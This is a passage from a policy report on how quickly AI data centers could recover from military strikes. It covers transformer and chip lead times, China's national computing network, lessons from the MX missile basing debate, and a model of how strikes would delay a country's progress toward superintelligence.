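President Trump used a different part of the act in April 2026. Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) declares transformers, circuit breakers, substations and electrical steel essential to national defense, and calls the country's capacity to produce grid equipment "dangerously limited." It authorizes purchases and financial support for manufacturers. But Mondaq's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* explains that the determination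 doesn't directly require companies to do anything. The Department of Energy had not yet named any projects or funding when the determination was published, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*.

Chips are easier to divert than transformers. A rack of GPUs made for one company will work in another company's building if the power and cooling are suitable, but a large transformer has to match the local voltage and the rest of the substation. The US Government Accountability Office reports that officials and companies named this lack of standardization as an obstacle to a federal transformer reserve, and warned that buying transformers for one could worsen the shortage.

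Other AI projects could supply compatible equipment. Microsoft is developing a 900-megawatt site next to the Abilene campus. That site might have suitable transformers if it connects to the grid at the same voltage. Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova, with nearly a gigawatt of total capacity, and hasn't said where it will use them all. Taking equipment from another project would delay it, and the same attack might damage a neighboring site.

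The fastest option would be to postpone rebuilding and rent chips elsewhere. Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses together have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, somewhat more than Abilene. If Microsoft gave up both, a project with an off-site checkpoint could probably resume within days or weeks, depending on how much its engineers had to change. Microsoft and its customers would lose the use of those chips, and the country would still have a million fewer H100-equivalents than before the strike.

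These measures would work much better for one campus than for many. Replacing the chips at ten campuses the size of Abilene would take about four months of the world's memory production, and all ten would need the same few spare transformers. Attacks on chip factories would further reduce the supply of chips.

### The slowest item in each case

The owner can order everything at once, so the total time depends on the slowest item plus any installation that has to wait for it. The table assumes that the campus keeps its grid connection rights. The emergency estimates are rough and assume that a government gives one campus priority over other customers.

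| What the campus loses | Slowest item at normal lead times | Slowest item with emergency priority |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment only | Large transformers: 2–4 years | Large transformers: a few months if compatible ones exist, otherwise 5–16 months |
| Chips only | Accelerators: 1–2 years | Delivery and installation of accelerators: 3–6 months |
| Everything | Large transformers: 2–4 years | Buildings: 16 months for the first, up to 29 for all eight |

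If a strike destroyed only the power equipment, the owner would have hundreds of thousands of working GPUs and no way to run them. Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* notes that electrical equipment may account for less than 10 percent of a data center's cost, yet a delay in any part of it can stop the whole project. Moving the GPUs would help only if another site had spare power and the right cooling. The owner could prepare by storing spare transformers away from the campus. A complete set would cost at most about $1.6 billion, or 5 percent of the campus's cost, and would remove the longest wait in rebuilding.

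Partial recovery might come sooner. Epoch AI notes that Abilene's smaller substation can power two of the eight buildings. If that substation still worked, a quarter of the computing capacity could return while the owner waited for the other transformers. Gas turbines could power more if the switchgear and smaller transformers between them and the buildings were intact.

Sabotage might destroy the chips and leave everything else working, though an attack from the air probably would not. The owner would then mainly have to wait for new accelerators. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025 and the first building was fully operational by late September, so three months is a reasonable estimate for installing the first replacements. The Memphis project suggests a smaller cluster could start sooner.

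If the whole campus were destroyed, the slowest item to replace would depend on whether the owner received emergency priority for equipment. With priority, new transformers might arrive within 16 months, and the chips could arrive before the buildings were ready for them. The owner could then save the most time by finding existing buildings with suitable power, as xAI did in Memphis, though few could house a gigawatt of equipment. At normal lead times, the transformers would delay reopening the most, and four-year waits for them would leave finished buildings empty. Amazon's damaged sites in the Gulf were still out of service after eight months, which is consistent with either case.

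### Better chips in the new campus

The replacement chips would probably be better than the ones destroyed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that a campus under construction in neighboring Shackelford County will have the equivalent of 4.2 million H100s on 2 gigawatts of power when it is finished in late 2028. That is about 2.5 times as much computing per gigawatt as at Abilene, which has the equivalent of 1.0 million H100s on 1.2 gigawatts.

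With chips of that generation, a rebuilt Abilene could regain its original computing power using about 480 megawatts, or two fifths of its former supply. Four of its eight buildings would be more than enough. At the original pace of construction, those four would be ready after 24 months, compared with 29 months for all eight, and they would need fewer transformers.

Surviving buildings might need major work to house the new chips. Spencer and Singh expect the power density of AI servers to increase fourfold between 2025 and 2027. Cooling pipes and power lines designed for older racks might be inadequate, and the floors might be too weak, since a full rack can weigh more than a pickup truck. An owner that had lost only its chips might choose the older model because it would fit the existing building.

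Rivals could buy better chips too. Epoch AI has found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months. If that pace continued, the record would grow about 18-fold during a 29-month rebuild. A campus rebuilt with 2.5 times its old capacity would then be about one-seventh as large, relative to the record, as it was before the strike.

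## China's national computing network and East Data West Computing

A project that lost a campus could resume training before rebuilding if it had suitable chips elsewhere. China is connecting data centers across the country into one network, which might supply such chips. But even if the network can rent out computers at many sites, those computers can't necessarily train one large model together.

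### From eight hubs to a national network

China's East Data West Computing program is meant to send data from the east to computers in the west. In 2022, eastern China had 80 percent of the country's computing power, while the west had 70 percent of its renewable energy, according to ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*.

The government's 2021 plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, names eight computing hubs. Four cover populous regions: Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei; the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai; Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao; and Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, which have cool climates and plenty of renewable energy. The plan assigns them mainly work that can wait, such as offline analysis and storing backups. It limits the one-way delay to 20 milliseconds for the large data center clusters and 10 milliseconds for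 data centers inside cities.

Construction of the eight hubs and ten clusters officially began in February 2022, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defense research center. A hub is a whole region, and even a cluster contains many data centers. Langfang, a city about an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centers, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

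A second plan, in December 2023, covered connecting the hubs into an integrated national computing network. It also called for the hubs to receive more than 60 percent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). In April 2026 China's leaders made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, with those for water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics (Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026)).

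The network is also part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the plan calls for extending East Data West Computing and building several tiers of computing facilities. The plan also favors large, concentrated facilities and proposes studying whether to build very large AI clusters.

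*全国一体化算力网加快建设* (Liu, 2026) reports that 145 trunk cables connected the hubs by the end of 2025, and that a signal from any province could reach them within 20 milliseconds. A signal can cross 4,000 kilometers of fiber in that time. The 20-millisecond limit matters most for services that have to respond quickly, while training depends more on bandwidth. Government guidelines call for connections of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between the hubs and areas of high demand, according to *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺* (Wang and Yang, 2026). Conventional training of a trillion-parameter model with five-second steps would need at least four dedicated 800-gigabit connections.

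### The stated aims

Cheap power is the best-known reason for building in the west. Xinhua reports that renewable electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and that data centers there can use outside air for cooling nearly ten months a year. The government also wants to bring investment to poorer provinces, prevent haphazard construction, and make computing cheaper for small companies.

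The savings on power may be modest for AI. Officials justified the program by saying that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But ChinaTalk estimates that electricity accounts for only about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility over three years, because the chips and buildings cost much more.

No public government document appears to present the network as protection against attack. Neither the 2021 plan nor the passages on computing in the five-year plan mention war. The 2021 plan's security provisions cover reliable equipment, personal data and leaks, and the emergencies it lists are public health crises and natural disasters. Backups in the western hubs could help after an attack, but the plan assigns storage there because storage doesn't require fast responses.

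All About Industries' *China tests CENI, its new data highway* reports that Beijing considers a national computing supply crucial for defense. Hanso suggests that the armed forces might use the hubs for AI. Neither point means that the government designed the network to survive a war. Defense planners may have reasons they don't publish, but a government mainly worried about strikes would probably limit how much computing each place could hold, whereas China has steered it into designated hubs. Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, has acknowledged that concentrating computing creates security challenges as well as efficiencies, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on a national computing network*.

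### How much computing the hubs hold

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" (computing on chips suited to AI) in June 2026, 177 percent more than a year earlier. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second. According to *我国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成* (Cui, 2026), the figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI training.

An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion such operations per second, so the national total is equivalent to roughly 2.2 million H100s, only a little more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for the Abilene campus. The comparison is rough, because chips with the same rated speed can differ in memory and networking, and official statistics may count some capacity that Epoch AI would not.

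Wang and Wu report that the eight hubs held more than 80 percent of the country's intelligent computing at the end of March 2026. The national total was then 1,882 EFLOPS, so the hubs had at least 1,500, or an average of about 190 each. The government doesn't appear to have published a full breakdown by hub for 2026. Hanso lists 2024 figures of about 50 EFLOPS each for Inner Mongolia and for Qingyang, the cluster in the Gansu hub, and 55 for Guizhou. But the list mixes figures for 16-bit and 32-bit calculations, so adding them up would be misleading.

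According to more recent figures in Lian (2026), Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 EFLOPS, 96 percent of it intelligent computing. That is about 6 percent of the national total in March, if Hohhot and the national government measure capacity in the same way. The first phase of one industrial park in Qingyang will provide 108 EFLOPS when finished, about 5 percent of the national total in June, according to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026).

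Even if the hubs hold a large share of China's computing power, much of it may be outside the west. In the 2025 ranking that ChinaTalk cites, Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu had the most computing power, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. ChinaTalk argues that most new capacity goes to cheaper districts around the rich eastern cities, where companies can find technicians and customers. The program allowed for building near cities from the start, since half of its eight hubs surround major ones.

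### Idle centers and mixed chips

It isn't clear how much of this capacity could train a frontier model. The official total doesn't separate chips used for training from those that run finished models. In March 2026, a Chinese industry newspaper cited by ChinaTalk reported that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computers, which are poorly suited to AI training.

Much of the capacity is idle. Hanso reports that 34 to 41 percent of racks were in use in three western clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei. An AI computing center outside one western city had filled less than half of its rack space, and its installed servers were busy less than 30 percent of the time. Xia Lixue, the head of the AI computing company Infinigence, told Wang and Yang that China's AI computing centers average less than 60 percent utilization. Infinigence sells software that pools scattered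 chips, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the waste.

Large developers are still short of chips. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said the company didn't have enough computing power. Chips can sit idle despite this shortage because a developer that needs thousands of identical chips on one fast network can't use a few idle ones in each of many cities.

If 40 percent of the national total were idle, the idle capacity would be about 870 EFLOPS, eight times the planned capacity of the Qingyang park. A project that lost a large cluster could use only a small part of this capacity, because the idle time is spread over many owners and different hours of the day. The government could instead clear other customers' work from one or two large clusters.

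Half-empty data centers in western China might also speed recovery after a campus is destroyed. Those with unused power could house replacement chips before new buildings were ready, although rooms designed for ordinary servers might not have enough cooling for dense AI racks.

Another obstacle is that China's computing centers use more than ten types of chip, with different software, compilers and communication protocols. An official plan for connecting the centers, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to assign work across different owners and chip designs by 2026, and to connect most public computing through common standards by 2028. This would help send each job to a center that can run it, but splitting one training run among several chip types is harder. Google has used Decoupled DiLoCo to split a run between two types of TPU, but it designed both chips and much of their software.

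### Claims of long-distance training

In December 2025 Chinese state media announced a distributed computing pool about 2,000 kilometers across. Gizmodo (2025) traces the announcement to the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. The pool uses the Future Network Test Facility, also known as the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), an experimental network with 55,000 kilometers of optical links between 40 cities.

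*China unveils largest AI supercomputer* (Aliyeva, 2025) reports that the connected centers operate at about 98 percent efficiency and mentions training models with hundreds of billions of parameters. No outside group appears to have confirmed the efficiency figure, which is also hard to interpret without knowing how many chips were involved and how much data they exchanged.

One data transfer provides firmer evidence of what the network can do. The network carried 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Tom's Hardware gives the distance as 1,000 kilometers. The average speed works out to 100 gigabits per second. That is about three times what Decoupled DiLoCo might need for a trillion-parameter model, but conventional training would need 32 times as much.

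According to All About Industries, Liu Yunjie, the network's chief scientist, says it loses no data packets and delays vary by less than 20 microseconds under full load. Both would help with synchronous training, because a lost or late packet can make every chip wait. These figures are also the project's own measurements.

Huawei makes a similar claim for equipment that carries data between distant centers without loss. At a trade show in Shanghai in June 2026, it advertised more than 98 percent computing efficiency over long distances. Wang and Yang's report on the show gives no distance, bandwidth or model size. NVIDIA's figure of 96 percent for training between Chicago and Ashburn is more informative because the company disclosed the model, the number of GPUs and the distance.

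Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications have tested training across data centers with Huawei's Ascend chips. Their paper, *GeoPipe*, reports that an improved pipeline reduced the share of time the chips were idle by up to 79 percent. A reduction of that size would, for example, lower idle time from 20 percent to about 4 percent. The experiment supports the idea that Chinese chips and network equipment could be used for such training, but a pipeline between sites would offer little protection from a strike.

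Telecom operators have built networks that could connect more of these centers. China Mobile's Hubei branch reports delays of 1 millisecond within a city, 5 milliseconds across the province and 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and the eight national hubs. It says it has 42 computing nodes in operation or under construction. These figures don't show whether the nodes could train a model together.

Cui reports that Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, believes network delays around Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei are low enough to split one computing task among different places, using data parallelism or a sequence of stages. Sites in that region could be far enough apart that a strike on one would not damage the others, though they might share power supplies.

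Fast connections are getting cheaper on some routes. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told Wang and Yang that a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing now costs 200,000 to 300,000 yuan per year, down from more than 1 million two years earlier. At 300,000 yuan each, the 32 lines needed for conventional training of a trillion-parameter model would cost about 9.6 million yuan ($1.4 million) per year, which is very little compared with the cost of the chips. Other routes can be far more expensive. Hanso cites 160,000 yuan per month for a private line of just one gigabit per second.

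Fang argues that Chinese companies should connect scattered sites because the limits of their chips make it hard to build one very powerful cluster. Export controls on the best foreign chips could strengthen this incentive. Chinese developers might then adopt long-distance training for commercial reasons and gain some protection from strikes as a side effect.

### Hard to disable, but not yet one training system

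The network gives China many places to compute. *Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) makes the general case for digital "strategic depth," a military term for having room to absorb an attack and keep fighting. If the eight hubs were equal in size and together held 80 percent of China's intelligent computing, destroying every data center in one hub would leave 90 percent of the national total. Each hub covers a large area with many sites, so destroying one would take far more than one strike.

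The state could also find replacement computing quickly. Wang and Wu report that a monitoring system at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen covers about 72 percent of the country's intelligent computing and shows where the chips are and how busy they are. State-owned telecom companies are among the largest investors in the hubs, which should make it easier for the government to reassign their machines in an emergency. The monitoring system would need a backup elsewhere, since a strike on Shenzhen could disable it when the government needed it.

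In ordinary use, though, the network is mainly a market. A government spokesperson said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role in building it, according to Liu. The national platform has more than 10,000 business users, who can choose among over 2,000 computing products from about 200 providers. The platform is meant to match each job with a suitable data center. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a working group on standards for the network, compares large-model training to a delivery truck that can wait in line while ambulances go ahead.

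Officials see scattered computing power as a problem. Shao (2026), in *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐*, writes that the network's difficulties include a fragmented layout, incomplete records of existing resources and weak coordination between regions. The same article describes China Mobile's plans for several centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each and a distributed network for running finished models. The company is thus spreading out the work that is easiest to divide and building large clusters for the rest.

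No Chinese developer appears to have described a frontier pretraining run across distant hubs. ByteDance transfers model parameters between data centers only for testing, over a link that is far too slow for conventional training of a very large model.

For now, the market description fits the evidence better, so national capacity is a poor guide to how safe a particular training run is. If a developer trained a model only in the 108-EFLOPS park in Qingyang, a strike there would remove about 5 percent of China's intelligent computing but all of the run's chips. The government might replace them within days or weeks by taking over another large cluster with the same type of chip. The developer could resume the run there only if it had a recent checkpoint outside Qingyang and software that ran on the second cluster.

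## The American debate over basing the MX missile

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States looked for a way to protect a small number of very valuable weapons from a surprise attack. Its land-based nuclear missiles stood in underground silos whose locations the Soviet Union knew, and Soviet warheads were becoming accurate enough to destroy them. The government considered dozens of ways to hide, move or spread out its next missile, the MX. Planners calculated how many targets they would need and what each would cost, and a developer that spreads AI training over several sites faces the same questions.

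### From bomber bases to silos

The Air Force had faced a similar problem with its bombers. In 1951 RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, began studying how well American bombers could operate after an atomic attack. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared bases by their distance from targets, from supplies and from the places where an enemy could launch an attack. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the bombers' flights but were easier for Soviet aircraft to reach. The study estimated how many bombers each plan would lose on the ground, and it favored keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refueling.

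Long-range missiles soon weakened the protection that distance gave. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against missiles that arrived with almost no warning.

Concrete silos protected American missiles as long as Soviet warheads usually missed by a wide margin. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) dates the search for a better way to base the missiles to the mid-1960s, when engineers could see that fixed targets would eventually become vulnerable. By 1983 the Soviet Union had more than 600 large, accurate missiles of two new types. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), a panel appointed by Ronald Reagan, concluded that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of their force.

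Each MX would carry ten warheads, which made it a more tempting target. The Soviets could destroy all ten by aiming two of their own warheads at its silo.

### Two hundred missiles among 4,600 shelters

In 1979 President Carter chose a plan to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, spaced about a mile apart. One shelter would hold the missile and the other 22 would hold decoys. A large truck would move the missile and decoys among the shelters so that an observer couldn't tell which shelter held the missile. The main public analysis of the plan is *MX Missile Basing* (1981), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for Congress.

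To be sure of destroying one missile, the Soviets would have to attack all 23 shelters. They would use at least 23 warheads to destroy the missile's ten, a much worse exchange for them than using two to destroy ten.

The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that each attacking warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying its shelter, and that the United States wanted 100 missiles to survive. If S is the number of shelters and W the number of attacking warheads, then as long as W is no larger than S,

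surviving missiles = (S − 0.85 × W) ÷ 23.

With 4,600 shelters and 2,700 attacking warheads, about 100 missiles would survive ((4,600 − 2,295) ÷ 23). The table shows what the United States would have needed for 100 missiles to survive larger attacks. Costs are in 1980 dollars and include operation until 2000.

| Soviet warheads available | Shelters | Missiles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 4,600 | 200 | $43 billion |
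| 7,000 (possible by 1990) | 8,250 | 360 | $62 billion |
| 12,000 (possible by 1995) | 12,500 | 550 | $83 billion |

### More warheads

If the Soviets had built 7,000 warheads for this purpose and the Americans had stopped at 4,600 shelters, the plan would have failed. One warhead per shelter would have left about 30 missiles. A second round with the remaining 2,400 warheads would have reduced that to about 17. Most of the second round would have hit shelters already destroyed, because the Soviets wouldn't have known which were still standing.

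The United States could have responded by building more shelters. Going from the first row of the table to the second would have cost $19 billion, or about $4.4 million for each additional Soviet warhead. The Soviets might have paid less per warhead, since their largest missiles had room for more. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces doubted that adding shelters would clearly be cheaper than adding warheads.

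To have enough shelters by 1990, the government would also have had to choose a faster construction rate by 1983 or 1984, probably before it knew how many warheads the Soviets intended to build. A system with only half as many shelters as attacking warheads would have been little better than ordinary silos.

Defensive missiles offered another way to increase the number of warheads the Soviets would need. The Army proposed hiding one defense unit in each cluster, where it would shoot down the first warhead aimed at the occupied shelter. Since the Soviets wouldn't know which shelter that was, they would have to aim two warheads at each of the 23 shelters, or 46 for each MX missile they wanted to destroy. Such a defense would have required the United States to amend or leave the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles.

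### A broken secret

If the Soviets had learned where every missile was, they could have aimed one warhead at each and destroyed about 170 of the 200, leaving the other 4,400 shelters alone.

A missile was hard to hide, even in a closed shelter. The missile and its launcher weighed about 500,000 pounds, enough to tilt the ground slightly nearby. They contained a great deal of metal, gave off heat and traces of chemicals, and carried warheads that emitted radiation. Each shelter could use 10 to 20 kilowatts of electricity, so the empty ones might need equipment that used the same amount. The decoys had to imitate all of this well enough to fool sensors that the Soviets might not yet have invented.

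Even a partial leak would have helped the Soviets. If a hidden sensor in the middle of a cluster could detect when a passing truck was carrying the real missile, the Soviets would have known which half of the cluster held the missile and needed only about half as many warheads. The United States might not have noticed the leak. But Soviet leaders would have taken a great risk by starting a nuclear war based on what they had inferred about the missiles' locations.

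### Submarines, aircraft, trucks and trains

Small submarines were probably the best protected of the alternatives. The Office of Technology Assessment outlined a fleet of 51, each carrying four missiles, with about 28 of the submarines at sea at any time. It found no existing or foreseeable technology that would let the Soviets attack them effectively. The fleet would have cost about $39 billion, slightly less than the shelters. The first submarine would have been safe as soon as it went to sea, whereas the shelters would have protected the missiles only after thousands of shelters were built.

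However, the first of the submarines probably couldn't have entered service before 1990, and three shipyards would have had to learn to build them. The Navy showed little interest and the Air Force opposed the idea. Well over half of the country's strategic nuclear force would also have been at sea, so an unexpected advance in detecting submarines could have endangered most of it at once.

Aircraft could have carried the missiles out of danger if they took off as soon as an attack began. They would have had to land within about five to eight hours, and the Soviets could have destroyed the airfields by then. Keeping the aircraft in the air permanently would have removed the need for warning, but would have cost $80 billion to $100 billion.

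An attacker who didn't know the position of a truck or train carrying the MX would have to bombard the whole road or rail network, and greater accuracy would hardly help. But a loaded truck would have weighed 500,000 to 600,000 pounds, and no state allowed more than 100,000 on its highways. It would also have been too tall for many underpasses and perhaps too heavy for bridges. Trains could have carried the weight, but they would have needed priority on busy single-track lines and would have been exposed to accidents and sabotage.

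The Congressional Research Service listed twelve alternatives, including the much cheaper one of deciding that the existing missiles weren't vulnerable after all.

### The end of the shelter plan

The shelters needed so much land that they became a political problem in Nevada and Utah. Construction would have directly disturbed about 200 square miles. Plants recover slowly in the desert, and erosion and traffic could have ruined thousands of square miles of grazing land around the sites. The project could have drawn up to 250,000 people, including workers and their families, into thinly populated valleys. If the Soviets had attacked the shelters, radioactive fallout could have killed from under 5 million to more than 20 million people, depending on the wind.

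Reagan abandoned the plan in October 1981. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983), he later told Congress that hiding missiles was a "fundamentally sound" idea, but that the cost had reached $40 billion to $50 billion and the plan placed too great a burden on westerners. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces agreed that shelters would have protected the missiles reasonably well and also cited local opposition. Concerns about cost and land therefore ended the plan before anyone could find out whether the missiles' locations would stay secret.

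### Closely spaced silos and the final deployment

In November 1982 Reagan proposed almost the opposite arrangement, with 100 missiles in 100 new silos packed close together in Wyoming. The plan, known as Dense Pack, relied on fratricide, in which the first warheads to explode would destroy or deflect those arriving just behind them, so some silos would survive. The plan would cost $26.4 billion and use much less land. But one explosion could destroy several silos unless they were far stronger than any yet built, and nobody fully understood fratricide.

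Members of the House ridiculed both theories. "Pearl Harbor was the original Dense Pack," one California Democrat said, according to Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted*. That December, the House voted against money for producing the missile.

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces then recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, whose apparent vulnerability had prompted the search for another basing method. It argued that the silos were less vulnerable than they seemed because the Soviets would also have to destroy American bombers. If the Soviets timed their warheads to hit the silos and bomber bases simultaneously, most of the bombers on alert would escape, because the missiles aimed at the silos took longer to arrive and their launch would give warning. If the Soviets launched all their missiles at once, warheads would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before the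 silos, and the United States could fire its missiles in between.

For the longer term, the commission wanted a small missile with a single warhead, so that no missile would be worth much more as a target than the warhead needed to destroy it. Steven Miller, in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, called the report "a shrewdly crafted political package" intended to appeal to several groups.

Reagan accepted the recommendations in April 1983, but Congress later limited the number of missiles in silos to 50. The Air Force deployed them in Wyoming starting in 1986 and retired the last in 2005. A plan to put another 50 on trains ended with the Cold War, so after more than a decade of studies, every MX that entered service was in a fixed silo at a known location.

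### Hiding a data center

An AI developer could not copy the shelter plan directly, because large data centers are too conspicuous. Epoch AI estimates their size partly from satellite images. At 20 kilowatts each, the 4,600 MX shelters would have used 92 megawatts in total. The computing equipment at OpenAI's Abilene campus uses about nine times as much. To look like a working campus, an empty building would need a similar electricity supply and would have to give off a similar amount of heat.

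A developer might still be able to hide which campus was running a job. Suppose it had four similar campuses, one training a new model and three answering users' questions. It could move the training run by sending a checkpoint to another campus, which could take less than two minutes over a fast link. The Air Force would have needed a truck to move a 500,000-pound load. A rival that didn't know which campus had the training run would have to attack all four to stop it.

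But this secret might be hard to keep, because engineers, network operators and power companies could all learn where the run was, and a large training job can cause distinctive swings in electricity use. Secrecy would also do little against a rival that wanted to destroy as much computing power as possible, since the other campuses would be valuable targets too. A Soviet warhead that hit an empty shelter would have destroyed some concrete and a decoy, while a strike on the wrong campus would still destroy hundreds of thousands of chips.

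### Missiles work alone

A surviving MX could carry out its mission even if the other 199 were destroyed. It needed a launch order, which could be very short. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that 20 bits are enough for more than a million different messages. Planners could therefore provide several backup radio links, including one through an aircraft that was always in the air.

Two sites training a large model conventionally have to exchange trillions of bits at every step, far more than the backup radios for the MX could have carried. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the sites operate more independently, as the missiles could, but they still need a link and a syncer to produce one model.

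Missiles that survived an attack would have been useless if nobody could send them orders, so the planners treated communications as part of the basing problem. An AI developer would likewise have to include its controllers, job schedulers and cables in its plans for surviving a strike.

### What the survivors can do

The shelter plan only had to save enough missiles to retaliate, which its designers put at 100. Those missiles could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour. Soviet leaders who expected such a response would have had good reason not to attack.

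MAIM borrows its logic from nuclear deterrence, but chips that survive a strike can't retaliate as surviving missiles could. Any punishment would have to come from the country's armed forces or economy. Spreading chips across several sites would still reduce what the attacker gained, which might make an attack less attractive. If a project lost half of its chips midway through a 100-day run, the other half would need about 100 more days to finish instead of 50.

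A state attacking data centers would also have more time than the Soviet Union, which would have had to destroy the missiles almost at once, before the United States could launch them. It could strike again weeks later, as Iran did in the Gulf, and use satellite images to avoid wasting weapons on buildings it had already destroyed.

An AI developer has an advantage over the MX planners because it can benefit from far fewer sites. A few hundred shelters would have been nearly useless against thousands of warheads, but even a second training site could preserve half of a project's chips after a single strike. The developer can also rebuild afterward, whereas the MX planners were preparing for a nuclear war that might have left nobody to rebuild.

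### The cost of one more target

Dispersal works best when adding a target costs the defender less than attacking it costs the enemy. Expanding the MX system from 4,600 to 8,250 shelters would have cost about $5 million per additional shelter, including the extra missiles. The Soviet Union would have needed another nuclear warhead to attack each additional shelter. Warheads were expensive, and arms control agreements might limit their number.

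A developer would pay about $31 billion to build a second Abilene, but if it divided the same chips between two sites, the extra cost would mainly be for the second grid connection, additional staff and the link between the sites. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, the network costs $410 million, or about $18 million per site. The other extra costs could be larger, but they would still be small compared with the cost of the chips.

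Attacking data centers costs much less than a nuclear attack on missile shelters would have. Iran disabled data centers with drones, and a major power has many conventional missiles. Striking 23 sites would not exhaust its arsenal, whereas striking 4,600 shelters might have exhausted the Soviet supply of warheads. Building thousands of training sites would be impractical, because each would need power, cooling and fast connections to the others.

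A developer can still limit how much the attacker gains from each hit. The commission wanted a missile with one warhead instead of ten for this reason, and the reasoning applies well to AI. Dividing one large campus into eight equal sites would cut the loss from a successful strike to an eighth. To do the same damage, the attacker would have to get past the defenses at all eight sites, and its leaders would have to be willing to launch a larger attack on the other country's territory.

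However, eight sites are also harder to defend than one. The Army's proposed defense of the MX could have concentrated on a single shelter in each cluster because the Soviets wouldn't have known which one it was protecting. An attacker can see where data centers are, though, and choose the one with the weakest defenses. If a country had enough air defenses for only two of the eight sites, the other six would have to rely on distance and the attacker's restraint.

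## A model of strikes on a whole country's computing power

The MX planners wanted the Soviet Union to lose more from an attack than it could gain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), think the attacker has the advantage in AI, because data centers are expensive, hard to hide and slow to replace. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes energy infrastructure among the possible targets. A state that expected such attacks would have less to gain from racing to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work), and it might agree to limits instead.

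Building data centers in remote places, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, might even make a strike easier for an attacker to justify, because fewer people would live nearby.

To test whether strikes could stop a rival, a 2026 study modeled how long the loss of computing power would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. The model covers all of a country's data centers, so it includes attacks much larger than a strike on one campus.

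### How the model works

The strike model starts with a target, which is the amount of effective computation a country needs to train an AI model of a given ability. Effective computation is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm achieves the same result with half as many operations, each chip provides twice as much effective computation. The targets came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and include targets for AI that outperforms human AI researchers and for superintelligence.

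The second part is a forecast of each country's computing power. It combines a projection of worldwide growth with Epoch AI's data on where the chips are. China's share of the world total falls from about 14 percent at the start to 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the author expects restrictions to reduce imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.

Software also improves, at a rate that depends on computing power. Researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that help with the research. A country that loses chips therefore loses some future software progress too.

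In the model, a strike removes existing computing power, the supply of new chips, or both. The delay is how much later the country reaches the target than it would have without the strike.

### Existing sites and chip supply

In the model, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing computing power, and nothing else, had very little effect on the date of superintelligence, because most of the computing power the country would eventually use didn't exist yet.

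As a simplified example, suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and plans to double the total every year. The table shows what it would have after different attacks, each of which removes 90 percent of its target. Destroyed chip factories stay out of service for the full two years.

| What the attacker destroys | Right after the strike | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
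| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Existing sites | 10 | 110 | 310 |
| Chip supply | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Existing sites and chip supply | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Both, and then new sites as they open | 10 | 11 | 13 |

If a strike hits only existing sites and construction continues on schedule, the country is back above 100 units within a year. It reaches 400 units only about three and a half months late.

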